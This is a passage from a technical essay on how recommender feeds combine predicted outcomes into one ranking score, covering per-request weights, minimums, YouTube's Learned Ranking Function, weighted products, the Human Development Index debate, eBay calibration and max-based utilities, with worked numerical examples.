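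The slopes are hard to find because they depend on the totals, which depend on the ranking, which in turn depends on the slopes. Only the ratio q/p affects the order, so Devanur and Gopi find it by binary search. They try a ratio, sort the candidates, calculate the totals and work out the slope ratio at those totals. If the slope ratio is higher than the ratio they tried, they raise their next guess, and if it is lower, they reduce it.

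Their paper mentions a search for "jaguar", which could mean the animal or the carmaker. Suppose there are four results, with invented relevance scores, and room to show two. Let utility be A·B, where A is the total relevance to the animal and B the total relevance to the car. Maximising A·B is the same as maximising log A + log B, which is concave and has slopes 1/A and 1/B. The weight on car relevance should therefore be A/B times the weight on animal relevance, so the meaning with less total relevance gets more weight. The table shows three steps of the search, with the top two scores in bold.

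| Result | Animal | Car | Score with car weight 1 | Score with car weight 4 | Score with car weight 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife guide | 11 | 2 | **13** | 19 | **16** |
| Zoo page | 9 | 2 | **11** | 17 | 14 |
| How the carmaker got its name | 5 | 4 | 9 | **21** | **15** |
| Car dealer | 1 | 5 | 6 | **21** | 13.5 |
| Totals, A and B | | | 20 and 4 | 6 and 9 | 16 and 6 |
| A/B | | | 5 | 0.67 | 2.67 |

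A weight of 1 is too low, because the totals it produces imply a weight of 5, and a weight of 4 is too high, because the implied weight is then 0.67. With a weight of 2.5, the implied weight is 2.67, which keeps the same two results on top, so the search can stop. The wildlife guide and the page about the name have a utility of 96, the highest of any pair. Equal weights would have put the guide and the zoo page on top, with a utility of 80.

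Sometimes no ratio matches the totals it produces, and the search ends between two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring items. Devanur and Gopi prove that one of these rankings does at least as well as the true optimum if it gets a small advantage, which is one extra item when the utility depends on the top k items.

How much that matters depends on the length of the list. Suppose posts with predictions of (10, 1), (1, 10) and (5, 5) compete for a single slot. The balanced post has the highest utility, 25 compared with 10 for each of the others, but no weights rank it first. The search ends at weights that tie the two lopsided posts, and the guarantee holds only because showing both would give (11, 11) and a utility of 121. One extra post is a small advantage in a feed of 35 but a large one when the screen shows one video at a time.

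### Fixed weights on LinkedIn's feed

Devanur and Gopi tried the method on one day's results from LinkedIn's news feed. For each request, they divided each objective's total by the highest total any ranking could have achieved, so the best possible score was 1. When they ranked by the plain sum of the two objectives, some requests scored well on one and rather poorly on the other. The same happened with other fixed weights and other samples. When they maximised the product of the two totals for each request, such cases almost disappeared.

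A second comparison, on about 33,000 requests, used advertising revenue and relevance to the user as the objectives. One formula added up revenue in the ordinary way but applied a curve to relevance that penalised low values steeply. The other measured relevance as a share of the best possible for that request and gave it the same weight in every request. The two formulas produced the same total revenue to within 1%. The curve gave higher relevance for the worst-served quarter of requests, most clearly in the bottom tenth, and lower relevance for the rest.

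The fixed formula put most ads in positions two to four, while the curve spread them out and made the tenth and last position the most common one for an ad. The test rules banned ads from the top slot and allowed at most four in the first ten.

These results come from predicted scores, not from users' reactions to the new feeds. They also show that improving the worst requests has to make others worse, because a fixed weighted sum already gives the highest average of one objective for a given average of the other. In a simulation with 500 requests, the averages were almost the same for all the formulas, but the concave ones gave higher scores in the bottom half and lower scores in the top half. A platform should accept this trade-off only if it thinks a request with almost no relevant posts is especially bad for the user, which seems plausible.

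With a curved utility over each request's totals, a platform can therefore still sort by a weighted sum, but it can't use the same weights for every request. Fixed weights are still right if the utility depends only on overall totals. Devanur and Gopi also cover utilities that add a function of the overall totals to the utilities of the separate requests. The weight on each prediction is then the sum of a part shared by all requests and a part specific to the request. A platform can compute the shared part in advance and find the request-specific part by binary search when the user opens the feed. This deals with two of the periods that Mertens and colleagues want to consider together, but only for rankings with two objectives.

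### Measuring the distance from an ideal

*Chebyshev scalarisation* can select points that no weighted sum reaches. The designer picks an ideal combination, usually better than anything achievable, and scores each option by its largest weighted shortfall. The version in Roijers and colleagues' survey is

score = −max(wi·|pi − Ti|) − ε·Σ wi·|pi − Ti|

where Ti is the total of outcome i, pi is its ideal level and ε is a very small positive number. The second term ensures that an improvement in any outcome still counts for something. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights of 1, the largest shortfall is 9 for the click-heavy and share-heavy rankings but only 5 for the balanced one, so the balanced ranking wins. Every point on the frontier is best for some choice of weights.

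The disadvantage is that the platform can't score items separately and add the results. Roijers and colleagues show this with rewards of (0, 3) and (3, 0), an ideal of (3, 3), weights of 0.5 and an ε of 0.01. The two rewards add up to the ideal, so their sum scores 0. Scored separately, each gets −1.515, for a total of −3.03. A feed that scored each post separately would reject posts that make up for each other's weaknesses.

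Chebyshev scalarisation is therefore most useful for choosing among a few complete options that can't be mixed, such as which of three settings to launch. For a long list, a smoothed version of the score is concave, so Devanur and Gopi's method could turn it back into a weighted sum with different weights for each request.

### Minimum levels and prices

Companies often find it easier to set a minimum for an outcome than to say what it is worth. *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems* (Agarwal et al., 2018) describes how LinkedIn chose its feed weights this way. LinkedIn aimed to maximise the share of feed sessions in which a member liked, commented on or shared something, without letting either active use of the feed or applications for recommended jobs fall by more than 1%.

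The score was still a weighted sum of three predicted probabilities, with the weight on the main outcome fixed at 1. An algorithm tried values for the other two weights on live traffic and updated its estimates every hour. It concentrated on the most promising values but occasionally tested others. The developers reported that a 36-hour search found better trade-offs than seven days of manual tuning.

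During the search, LinkedIn used each member's ID to decide which weights they got, so that their feed stayed consistent when they refreshed it. This is sensible for an experiment, but it means the weights vary between members rather than between one member's requests. If members kept the same weights for long, some could have consistently lopsided feeds while the totals looked fine.

When a company sets a minimum for one outcome while maximizing another, the weight on the first is the amount of the second lost per unit increase in the minimum. On the earlier curve of clicks and shares, suppose the company wants as many clicks as possible but requires at least 5 shares. The frontier has a slope of −0.5 there, so one more share would mean about half a click fewer, and a weight of 0.5 on shares produces exactly the same result as the minimum. If the company raises the minimum to 8, the weight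 has to rise to about 2. If the feed would meet the minimum anyway, the weight is zero.

*Optimizing for Member Value in an Edge Building Marketplace* (Acharya, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calculates such prices for individual people. LinkedIn suggests members to connect with, and it had trained its models mostly on data from active members, so inactive members received few invitations. The company first tried promoting inactive members at random, which gave inconsistent results. It then added a weighted term for retention to the score, which didn't improve retention among inactive members.

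The approach that worked was to require a minimum expected number of invitations for each inactive member in a chosen group. The score for suggesting member j to a user became

P(invite)·(1 + λj + P(accept)·(α + β·value of the connection))

where λj is the price of meeting member j's minimum. It is higher for people who are harder to get invitations for, and zero for those who would receive enough anyway. The score depends on the chance of an invitation as well as the price, so LinkedIn promotes inactive members mainly to people who are likely to invite them. Calculating the prices involved billions of variables and millions of minimums.

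A less demanding option is to set different weights for different groups of users. *Optimal Convergence for Stochastic Optimization with Multiple Expectation Constraints* (2019) describes this for the minimum gap between ads on a large social network, where the goal is to maximise revenue while protecting measures such as clicks on ads and on ordinary posts. One gap for everybody is often unwise, and choosing a gap for each person by experiment would be extremely hard, so the method estimates the best gap for each group.

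A weight derived from a required minimum measures how much of the main outcome the company gives up to meet that minimum, not how much the user gains. LinkedIn's 1% limit on losses was a business decision, and a 2% limit could have produced different weights even if members' preferences were the same. Strict minimums are also an odd way to describe anyone's utility, because under the 1% limit a 0.9% loss is acceptable, a 1.1% loss is not, and gains above the minimum have no value.

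### Keeping a trade-off steady at YouTube

Minimums do have a practical advantage over fixed weights when the models change. A new model can alter the spread of a prediction and so change how much its weight affects the ranking. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem at YouTube, where a learned system combines predictions to maximise users' long-term satisfaction while keeping secondary objectives above set levels. With fixed weights, the engineers often had to search for new ones after adding a feature or changing the model's design.

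They therefore made the system reset its weights during training. For each secondary objective, they set a minimum correlation between the ranking score and what users actually did. The system looks for weights that meet all these minimums while keeping the secondary terms as small as possible, so that they interfere little with the main objective. It calculates the correlations on videos that it promoted to the top at random, which makes the results depend less on the existing ranking. With one secondary objective, its weight is the solution of a quadratic equation.

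One alteration to the model's design moved a secondary objective by 13.15%. When the weights were reset to meet the minimum, the same alteration moved it by 1.46%, which Wu and colleagues consider small for that measure.

This is a single example, and YouTube didn't name the objective. It measures how steady the trade-off was, not whether it was good for users. But it does show that the feed can change considerably even when the weights stay the same, so a company that wants to preserve a particular balance may have to change its weights.

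## Outcomes that depend on one another, and scores that multiply

YouTube's ranking system multiplies its adjustable weighted sum by a number that depends on how likely the user is to click. Many other formulas also multiply predictions, for one of two reasons. The first is probability. People can be satisfied with a video only after they click on it, so the value of whatever follows has to be multiplied by the chance of a click. The second is the user's preferences, since a user may want an article to be both accurate and readable and get little from either quality without the other.

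### Value that follows a click

Suppose a user gets one unit of value from clicking on an item and being satisfied with it, and nothing otherwise. The expected value of showing the item is the chance of a click multiplied by the chance of satisfaction if the user clicks. The table compares this product with a plain sum for four items.

| Item | P(click) | P(satisfied if clicked) | Plain sum | Product |
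|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.0095 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The sum ranks A above B, although B is worth almost sixteen times as much. Nearly everyone who clicks on A is satisfied, but only 1 person in 100 clicks on it.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If satisfaction has a weight of 1, B ranks above A only when the weight on clicks is more than 1.55, and D ranks above C only when it is less than 1. This happens because satisfaction matters in proportion to the chance of a click. Ten more percentage points of satisfaction add 0.03 to the value of an item that 30% of users click, but only 0.001 to the value of an item that 1% click.

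A weighted sum is still the right formula if its terms are *joint outcomes*, such as "clicked and satisfied". Suppose a user values both satisfaction and sharing, and can do neither without clicking. Then

P(click) × [w1·P(satisfied if clicked) + w2·P(shared if clicked)] = w1·P(clicked and satisfied) + w2·P(clicked and shared)

The two sides are the same formula. The plain sum was wrong because it added a probability that applies to everyone who sees the item to one that applies only to people who click. An engineer can miss this mistake because a model trained only on clicked items outputs a number between 0 and 1, just as other probability models do.

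A platform can predict the joint outcome directly or multiply two predictions. A direct model is trained on every showing, but very few of those may be positive cases. With multiplication, each model learns one step, but relative errors compound. If the click prediction is 20% too high and the satisfaction prediction is 10% too high, the product is 32% too high. For items like A, the satisfaction model also has data only from the few people who clicked.

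The calculation so far assigns zero value when a user doesn't click. That is unrealistic, because a user who ignores one page of suggestions may find something good elsewhere.

### How YouTube orders a page of videos

YouTube's Learned Ranking Function takes account of what happens when the user doesn't click. Wu and colleagues assume that a user looks down a list one video at a time until they click or leave the page. At each video, the user clicks with probability p, leaves with probability a, or otherwise moves on to the next one.

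Let R be the later reward if the user clicks on a given video, which at YouTube means satisfaction with what the user goes on to watch, there or elsewhere on the platform. Let R0 be the later reward if the user leaves without clicking. The user must either leave or click on exactly one video, so the expected reward from the page is

P(leave)·R0 + P(click 1)·R1 + P(click 2)·R2 + ... = R0 + P(click 1)·(R1 − R0) + P(click 2)·(R2 − R0) + ...

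The model treats R0 as the same whatever the page contains, so the order affects only the terms after it. Write G for the gain R − R0. To find the best order, take two neighbouring videos and suppose the user has reached them. Their contribution is

- video 1 first: p1·G1 + (1 − p1 − a1)·p2·G2
- video 2 first: p2·G2 + (1 − p2 − a2)·p1·G1

Swapping them changes nothing above them. It changes nothing below them either, because the chance of getting past both is the same in either order. Subtracting one line from the other shows that video 1 should come first when

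p1·G1·(p2 + a2) > p2·G2·(p1 + a1)

or, after dividing both sides by (p1 + a1)(p2 + a2), when

[p1 / (p1 + a1)]·G1 > [p2 / (p2 + a2)]·G2

Each side now depends on a single video. Any list that isn't sorted by this score has two adjacent videos in the wrong order, and swapping them improves the list, so the best list is the sorted one. The fraction p / (p + a) is the chance that a user who stops at this video does so by clicking on it.

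Suppose a prank video has a 30% chance of a click, a 30% chance of driving the user away and a gain of 2. A cookery lesson has a 10% chance of a click, a 2% chance of driving the user away and a gain of 3. Multiplying the chance of a click by the gain ranks the prank first, 0.60 to 0.30, but the YouTube score ranks the lesson first, 2.5 to 1.0. Showing the prank first gives a total expected gain of 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.72. Showing the lesson first gives 0.30 + 0.88 × 0.60 = 0.83, because 88% of users neither click the lesson nor leave, and so go on to see the prank.

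The swapping argument comes from Aggarwal, Feldman and colleagues (2008), who used it in *Sponsored Search Auctions with Markovian Users* to order advertisements beside search results. They also found that the score gives the right order for whichever ads appear, but can't be used to choose which ones to leave out. In their example, three ads are worth $1, $2 and $0.85 each time a user looks at them, and the chances that the user then goes on to the next ad are 75%, 20% and 80%. The ads' scores are 4, 2.5 and 4.25. If the page has room for two ads, the two with the highest scores yield $1.65, while the first ad followed by the second yields $2.50. YouTube's theorem avoids this problem by ranking every candidate, which is reasonable for a long page but less so for a screen with three slots.

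The derivation also assumes that a video's chance of a click doesn't depend on the videos above it. Two near-identical clips would break that assumption.

YouTube tested the parts of the formula one at a time, in live experiments lasting on the order of weeks. It measured the results using its own estimate of users' long-term satisfaction.

| Change | Effect on satisfaction | 95% confidence interval |
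|---|---|---|
| Replace a hand-designed formula with click rate × gain | +0.21% | 0.04% to 0.38% |
| Replace click rate with click / (click + abandon) | +0.66% | 0.60% to 0.72% |
| Set the value of leaving, R0, to zero | −0.46% | −0.49% to −0.43% |
| Predict R and R0 separately, then subtract | −0.12% | −0.18% to −0.06% |

The 0.66% result is the best evidence for the derivation because that experiment changed only the click term. The 0.21% result also reflects a switch from a formula with tuned constants to a learned formula.

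Setting R0, the value of leaving, to zero can change the order of the videos, because R0 is subtracted from each video's later reward before multiplying by its click fraction. In a sum, subtracting the same number from every video would leave the order unchanged. Suppose two videos have click fractions of 0.9 and 0.6 and later rewards of 5 and 7. If leaving is worth nothing, their scores are 4.5 and 4.2. If leaving is worth 3, their scores are 1.8 and 2.4, and the second video moves ahead.

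When YouTube ignored the value of leaving, satisfaction from suggestions on the watch page rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across the whole platform fell. A team responsible only for that page would have counted the change as a success.

The full formula still contains a weighted sum. YouTube estimates a separate gain for each of its objectives, adds the gains with weights and multiplies the total by the click fraction. The click fraction applies to the whole sum because every gain depends on the same click. Whether the gains should be added depends on what users value.

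### Wanting several qualities at once

Two news articles might each be scored from 0 to 1 for accuracy and for readability. If the first scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for readability, and the second scores 0.5 for each, their sums are equal, but a reader who needs both qualities will prefer the second. Multiplying the scores gives 0.09 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so the second ranks higher.

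The general form is the *weighted product*, which raises each prediction to a power before multiplying:

score = o1^a1 × o2^a2 × ... × on^an

An exponent states a percentage effect. If a1 is 2, a 1% rise in o1 raises the score by about 2%, whatever the other predictions are. With exponents of 2 and 1, halving o1 cuts the score to a quarter, and o2 would have to quadruple to make up for it. (The 1% is relative, so a rise from 10% to 10.1% counts and a rise from 10% to 11% is ten times as large.)

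The trade-off rate between two predictions is therefore (a1/a2) × (o2/o1), whereas in a weighted sum it is w1/w2 everywhere. In a product, the lower one prediction is, the more a small increase in it is worth relative to the other. If either prediction is zero, the score is zero, however high the other is.

When scores are multiplied, units no longer matter, which removes one of the problems with reading weights. Measuring watch time in seconds instead of minutes multiplies every score by the same number, so the order doesn't change. But the zero point now matters, as it did for the value of leaving YouTube's page. Someone who rates articles from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ratings can get a different order from someone who rates them from 0 to 4.

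### When utility takes a multiplicative form

Keeney and Raiffa's textbook gives a condition under which a person's utility must be either a sum or a particular kind of product. A group of outcomes is *utility independent* of the rest if the person's preferences between gambles on that group stay the same whatever levels the other outcomes are fixed at. If this holds for every group, the outcomes are *mutually utility independent*. This condition is weaker than Fishburn's, which also requires people not to care how the outcomes are combined.

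Panchal's *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, a set of engineering lectures based on the textbook, shows how to test for utility independence using a fire department's response times. An interviewer asks what certain arrival time for the first ladder truck would be as good as an even chance of one minute or five, if the second truck always arrives in six minutes. The interviewer then repeats the question with the second truck arriving in eight minutes. If the answer changes, the first truck's arrival time isn't utility independent of the second's.

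When mutual utility independence holds, utility satisfies

1 + k·U = (1 + k·k1·u1) × (1 + k·k2·u2) × ... × (1 + k·kn·un)

or, in the special case where k is zero, U = k1·u1 + ... + kn·un. Here U and each separate utility u run from 0 at worst to 1 at best. The constant k1 is the utility of having the first outcome at its best and everything else at its worst. Setting everything to its best gives an equation for k:

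1 + k = (1 + k·k1) × (1 + k·k2) × ... × (1 + k·kn)

The earlier example of health and wealth fits this form. Health alone was worth 40% of having both, and wealth alone 20%, so k1 is 0.4, k2 is 0.2 and k is 5. The formula becomes 1 + 5U = (1 + 2·health) × (1 + wealth). For a healthy person without wealth, the right side is 3 × 1 = 3, so U is 0.4, which matches the 40% for health alone.

A plain product of health and wealth would have been zero for that person. The added 1s let either one have value without the other. A platform that multiplies raw predictions therefore assumes that a post with one quality at zero is worthless, however good the rest of it is. This is a much stronger assumption than that its users like qualities to come together.

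The outcomes are complements if k is positive, with each worth more when the other is present, and substitutes if k is negative. For the earlier user, a like added nothing to a share, so k is −1. Two ladder trucks also behave as substitutes. In Panchal's fitted formula, on a utility scale running from 0 down to −1, the worst delay of the second truck lowers utility by 0.19 if the first arrives at once and by 0.34 if the first takes twenty minutes.

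With ten outcomes, this form needs ten constants and a curve for each outcome, while the full expansion over ten yes-or-no outcomes needs 1,023 coefficients. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* shows that an analyst can establish that the form applies with only as many assumptions as there are outcomes, each about a trade-off between two outcomes or a gamble on one. The paper applied this method to a six-part decision about Mexico City's airport.

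The formula is economical because one number, k, governs every interaction, but this also limits the interactions it can represent. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) proves that k is positive exactly when all pairs of outcomes are complements and negative exactly when all pairs are substitutes. A feed's outcomes probably include pairs of both kinds. Likes and shares may partly duplicate each other while accuracy and readability reinforce each other, and no single k can represent both relationships. The fire department's formula avoids a similar restriction by combining the ladder trucks in one formula and the engines in another, then joining the two results.

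### The Human Development Index

In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) replaced a sum with a product in the Human Development Index, which ranks countries. The index had been the average of a country's scores for health, education and income. It is now their geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, which is a weighted product with equal exponents.

UNDP officials Klugman and Kovacevic (2011) explain in *Measuring Wellbeing* that the old average let a high score in one area make up for a low score in another at the same rate, however low the second was. They thought people needed at least a basic level of each, since access to education is of little use to someone who is starving. They also liked that when scores are multiplied, rescaling one of them can't change the ranking.

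For most countries the new formula makes little difference. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give Benin 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, and a geometric mean of 0.515. The plain average would be 0.525. The gap widens when the scores are far apart. Scores of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.07 have a plain average of 0.52, almost the same as Benin's, but a geometric mean of 0.34.

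UNDP still calculates the education score as a plain average of two measures, the years of schooling adults have had and the years children can expect, rather than multiplying them. Many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are trying to get every child through secondary school, and UNDP wants the children's expected schooling to make up for the adults' lack of it.

Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected to the trade-off rates that the product created. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated how much extra annual income per person would keep a country's index unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was 51 cents in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries, more than 17,000 times as much, although their incomes were only 460 times as high. A policy that lowered Zimbabwe's life expectancy by a year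 and raised average annual income by 52 cents would therefore have raised the country's index.

Zimbabwe had a life expectancy of roughly 47 years and an average income of roughly $176. The 2010 formula measured life expectancy from a minimum of 20 years, so losing one year out of 27 would cut the health score by 3.7%. It measured the logarithm of income from a minimum of $163, so the income score was only about 0.012. Raising that score by the 3.8% needed to restore the product would take about 50 cents of extra income, because income was so close to the minimum that almost any gain raised the score by a large percentage.

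Francisco Rodríguez, UNDP's head of research on the index, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that Ravallion's figures weren't valuations of anything. He argued that the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and isn't a utility function. He said the figures showed only that income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries.

In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion answered that UNDP couldn't dismiss trade-offs as irrelevant while changing the formula to allow imperfect substitution, "which is all about its tradeoffs". He agreed that the old average was wrong, but he preferred an index proposed by Satya Chakravarty. That index generalises the old one and also makes substitution imperfect, with less extreme rates of trade-off.

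Ravallion's argument is stronger. A formula that ranks countries implies a rate at which income makes up for years of life, whatever its designers call the total, and 51 cents is hard to defend even if the total measures capabilities. But his objection applies to a geometric mean with a minimum set just below the poorest country's income, not to complements in general. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* compares UNDP's formula with Ravallion's alternatives and finds that they rank countries in much the same order, and that where they differ, UNDP's results arguably fit the idea of capabilities better. However, a formula can rank countries sensibly overall and still imply absurd rates of exchange for the poorest ones.

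### How products go wrong in a feed

Many predictions in a feed are close to zero, so multiplying them can produce rates like Zimbabwe's on every page. For a video with a 1.5% chance of a like and a 0.09% chance of a share, a product with equal exponents makes one share worth about 17 likes. For a video with the same chance of a like but a 0.009% chance of a share, one share is worth about 170 likes, even though users' view of sharing hasn't changed.

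A product also magnifies prediction errors. If a model predicts a 0.02% chance of a share when the true chance is 0.01%, the error doubles the product but adds only 0.002 to a weighted sum with a weight of 20 on shares. The rarest outcomes are usually the hardest to predict, so a product tends to give the most influence to the least reliable predictions.

Designers add a small constant to predictions so that logarithms can handle zero, and this constant also limits the effect of these errors. Adding 0.1 percentage points turns the two share predictions into 0.12% and 0.11%, so the error raises the score by 9% instead of 100%. Designers should choose the constant as carefully as the exponents, because it determines which predictions are treated as too small to compare by ratio. A fixed minimum also works, but it gives every prediction below it the same value.

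Another error comes from multiplying averages. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) points out that if one option has the higher expected utility on every attribute taken separately, it must be the better option when utility is additive, but not when utility is multiplicative. Suppose a user wants videos that are both useful and enjoyable, and gets nothing from a video that is only one of the two:

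| Video | P(useful) | P(enjoyable) | Product of the two | P(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss: both or neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Steady: the two are independent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The steady video scores higher on each prediction and on their product, yet the hit-or-miss video is more likely to give the user what they want. The ranker can instead predict "useful and enjoyable" as one outcome, or multiply P(useful) by P(enjoyable if useful), which always gives the correct probability of both. Multiplying a click probability by satisfaction *given a click* is safe for the same reason. The UNDP's Inequality-adjusted Human Development Index has the same problem as the product of separate predictions. It adjusts health, education and income for inequality separately, so it doesn't reflect whether the same people are ill, unschooled and poor.

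Unwanted outcomes are hard to include in a product. Dividing by the chance of a report would make a post's score ten times higher if that chance fell from 0.01% to 0.001%, a difference hardly any user would notice. Multiplying by the chance that the post is not reported avoids this but has almost no effect, since a post with a 0.3% chance of a report keeps 99.7% of its score. Halving that score would require raising the factor to about the 230th power. It is usually simpler to multiply the other terms and then subtract a weighted report term, especially because users can report a post without clicking on it.

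Discounting a score by multiplication also has the wrong effect when the score is negative. A 25% discount turns −0.08 into −0.06, which moves the post up. X avoids this by making negative scores positive before it applies that discount.

### Calibration at eBay

A product is less sensitive than a sum to one kind of calibration error. If a model doubles every probability of a sale, every product doubles and the order stays the same. But the predictions have to be proportional to the true probabilities, not just in the right order. Suppose one ad has a 10% chance of earning $10 and another has a 2% chance of earning $60, so their expected revenues are $1.00 and $1.20. A model that output the square of each probability would still rank the ads correctly by chance of a sale, but multiplying its outputs by revenue would give 0.10 and 0.024, putting the wrong ad first.

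eBay had a formula with a related weakness. Hallman, in *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker*, describes how the company combined two models:

score = (sale-probability model)^α × (ordering model)^(1 − α)

The ordering model had learned only which of two items should rank higher. It did this well, but the same score could correspond to very different chances of a sale in different searches, and the scores could shift whenever eBay retrained the model. The combined score was therefore no longer a probability that eBay could safely multiply by revenue.

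In 2026 Hallman reported a replacement that uses only an item's *rank* according to the ordering model. For small probabilities, it is approximately

final probability ≈ (sale probability)^α × (a correction for the item's rank)

This is still a product, but eBay fits α and the corrections to actual sales, so the result again estimates the chance of a sale. Ranks should also change much less than raw scores when eBay retrains the ordering model.

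eBay compared two alternatives with the old formula in separate live tests. Ranking by an updated sale-probability model alone raised one measure of ad revenue by 1.35%, but it put much more expensive items at the top, and both clicks and sales suffered. With the rank correction added, the same revenue measure rose by 1.52% while clicks and sales improved. The tests ran separately, for two and three weeks, so the comparison between them is rough.

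Better calibration doesn't guarantee a better page. In tests on past data, the corrected model's average percentage error was about 35% higher than that of the sale-probability model alone, yet users did better with it. The ordering model contained information about item quality that the better-calibrated model lacked.

### Choosing between a sum and a product

A designer can settle most of the structure before tuning any numbers:

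1. For each prediction, write down who it applies to: everyone who sees the item, or only people who have already clicked. Multiply each prediction of the second kind by the chance of a click, or predict the joint outcome instead.
2. Work out what happens if the user doesn't click, and count only the gain over that.
3. Add the outcomes that follow a click unless there is evidence that they interact. Keeney and Sicherman's questions can supply it. If the outcomes' separate values add up to less than the value of having them all, the outcomes are complements on balance, and if they add up to more, they are substitutes.
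4. If the outcomes are complements, ask whether one is really worthless without the others. If it isn't, use Keeney and Raiffa's form or add constants before multiplying. Then do what Ravallion did and calculate the trade-off rates for the lowest predictions that real candidates have.
5. Subtract the outcomes that are bad whether or not the user clicks.

For a video site where users value satisfaction and learning separately, this might lead to

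P(click) × (w1·gain in satisfaction + w2·gain in learning) − w3·P(report)

If users turned out to want the two together, only the part in brackets would have to change.

The designer can check the choice between the sum and the product by finding pairs of candidates that the two rank in opposite orders and asking users which candidate they would rather have seen. This is a better test than a correlation over all candidates, because such pairs may barely affect the correlation.

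## Utilities that depend on the best or worst outcome, and lists of items

A user may care about an item's best quality more than about the total or the product of its qualities. Someone with five minutes to spare might be happy with a video that is very funny or very informative, but get little from one that is moderately both.

Suppose a platform scores videos from 0 to 1 on how funny and how informative they are. One video scores 0.5 on both, and a comedy clip scores 0.9 for funny and 0 for informative. The first video has the higher sum (1.0 versus 0.9), but the comedy clip has the higher maximum (0.9 versus 0.5).

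Changing the weights doesn't help if this user would be just as happy with a lecture that scores 0 and 0.9. For a weighted sum to rank both the clip and the lecture above the all-rounder, 0.9·w1 and 0.9·w2 must each be greater than 0.5·(w1 + w2). Adding these conditions gives 0.9·(w1 + w2) > w1 + w2, which is impossible for positive weights.

### From a sum to a maximum

A sum of transformed predictions can approximate a utility that depends on the best outcome much more closely than a plain sum can. If the system replaces each quality x with exp(βx) before adding, the constant β controls how much the best quality dominates. For a very small β, exp(βx) is almost 1 + βx, so the ranking is the same as for a plain sum. For a large β, the largest term outweighs all the others.

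The totals are easier to compare after converting them back to the original scale:

score = (1/β) · log[(exp(βx) + exp(βy)) / 2]

This step doesn't change the order. The score is close to the average of x and y when β is close to 0, and approaches their maximum as β becomes very large.

| Video | Average | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
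| Comedy clip (0.9, 0) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Excellent all-rounder (0.85, 0.85) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The clip overtakes the first all-rounder when β is about 0.5, but it overtakes the excellent one only when β reaches about 14. With n qualities, the exponential sum always ranks two items in the same order as the maximum does if their best qualities differ by more than log(n)/β, which is about 0.035 for two qualities and a β of 20.

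No sum of separately transformed predictions can match the maximum exactly. Raising a video's score for funny from 0.2 to 0.3 leaves the maximum unchanged if the video scores 0.8 for informative, but increases it if the video scores 0.1 for informative. In a sum, the same change in funny changes the total by the same amount in both cases.

Taking a maximum also requires the scores to be on the same scale. Clicks are so much more common than likes that the click prediction would nearly always be the largest of the raw predictions. A weight can correct for a difference in scale, but someone still has to decide what chance of a like is as good as a given chance of a click.

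### The best prediction and the best outcome

The maximum of the predictions can differ from the expected value of the best outcome. Suppose p is the chance that a video makes the user laugh, q is the chance that it teaches them something, and either is enough to make it worthwhile. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

A video with a 70% chance of making the user laugh and a 70% chance of teaching them something has a 91% chance of success, because either outcome is enough. A video with a 90% chance of a laugh and no chance of teaching anything has a 90% chance of success. Ranking by the maximum prediction puts the second video first, by 0.9 to 0.7, which is the wrong order for this user.

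The correct formula depends on how the outcomes overlap. If everyone who learns something also laughs, the chance of at least one is the larger of p and q. If nobody does both, it is p + q. If the outcomes are independent, a sum of transformed predictions, −log(1 − p) − log(1 − q), gives exactly the right order. If they are also both rare, p + q is nearly right. Alternatively, a platform could train a model to predict "laughed or learned something" directly.

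Errors in the predictions cause a different problem. Suppose a video's true scores are 0.5 for both qualities, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each prediction is right on average, but the larger of the two averages

0.5 + 0.1/√π ≈ 0.556

Taking the maximum tends to select predictions with favourable errors. If ten qualities all have a true value of 0.5, the maximum of their predictions is about 0.654 on average. A video with many middling qualities can therefore outrank one that is truly better at a single thing. A weighted sum doesn't have this bias, because its errors average out to zero.

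Exponentials have a similar bias even with one quality. At a β of 20, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 raise the average term as much as adding 0.1 to the prediction would, and errors twice as large raise it as much as adding 0.4. New posts could gain the most because they are usually the hardest to predict. A platform that wants to reward the best quality should therefore first shrink uncertain predictions towards the average, and avoid making β larger than its models' accuracy can support.

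### Vetoes and thresholds

Sometimes the worst quality matters most. If a post is a scam, for example, a large number of likes doesn't make up for it.

Suppose an ordinary post gets 0.30 from its positive terms and has a predicted 0.1% chance of being a scam. A fake giveaway gets 3.0 from its positive terms and has a predicted 40% chance. With a weight of −5 on scams, the giveaway scores 1.0 and the ordinary post 0.295, so the giveaway ranks first. Reversing the order requires a weight of about −6.8 or lower. If the giveaway got 30 from its positive terms, the weight would have to be about −74 or lower.

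A large enough penalty works as long as the positive terms have a limit, and that may be all a user needs. If being scammed is as bad as 50 likes are good, a weight of −50 on scams and 1 on likes represents the user's losses correctly. The giveaway's positive terms are also misleading, because many people who like it have been fooled. A like on a scam should have zero or negative value, which a separate term for likes can't represent.

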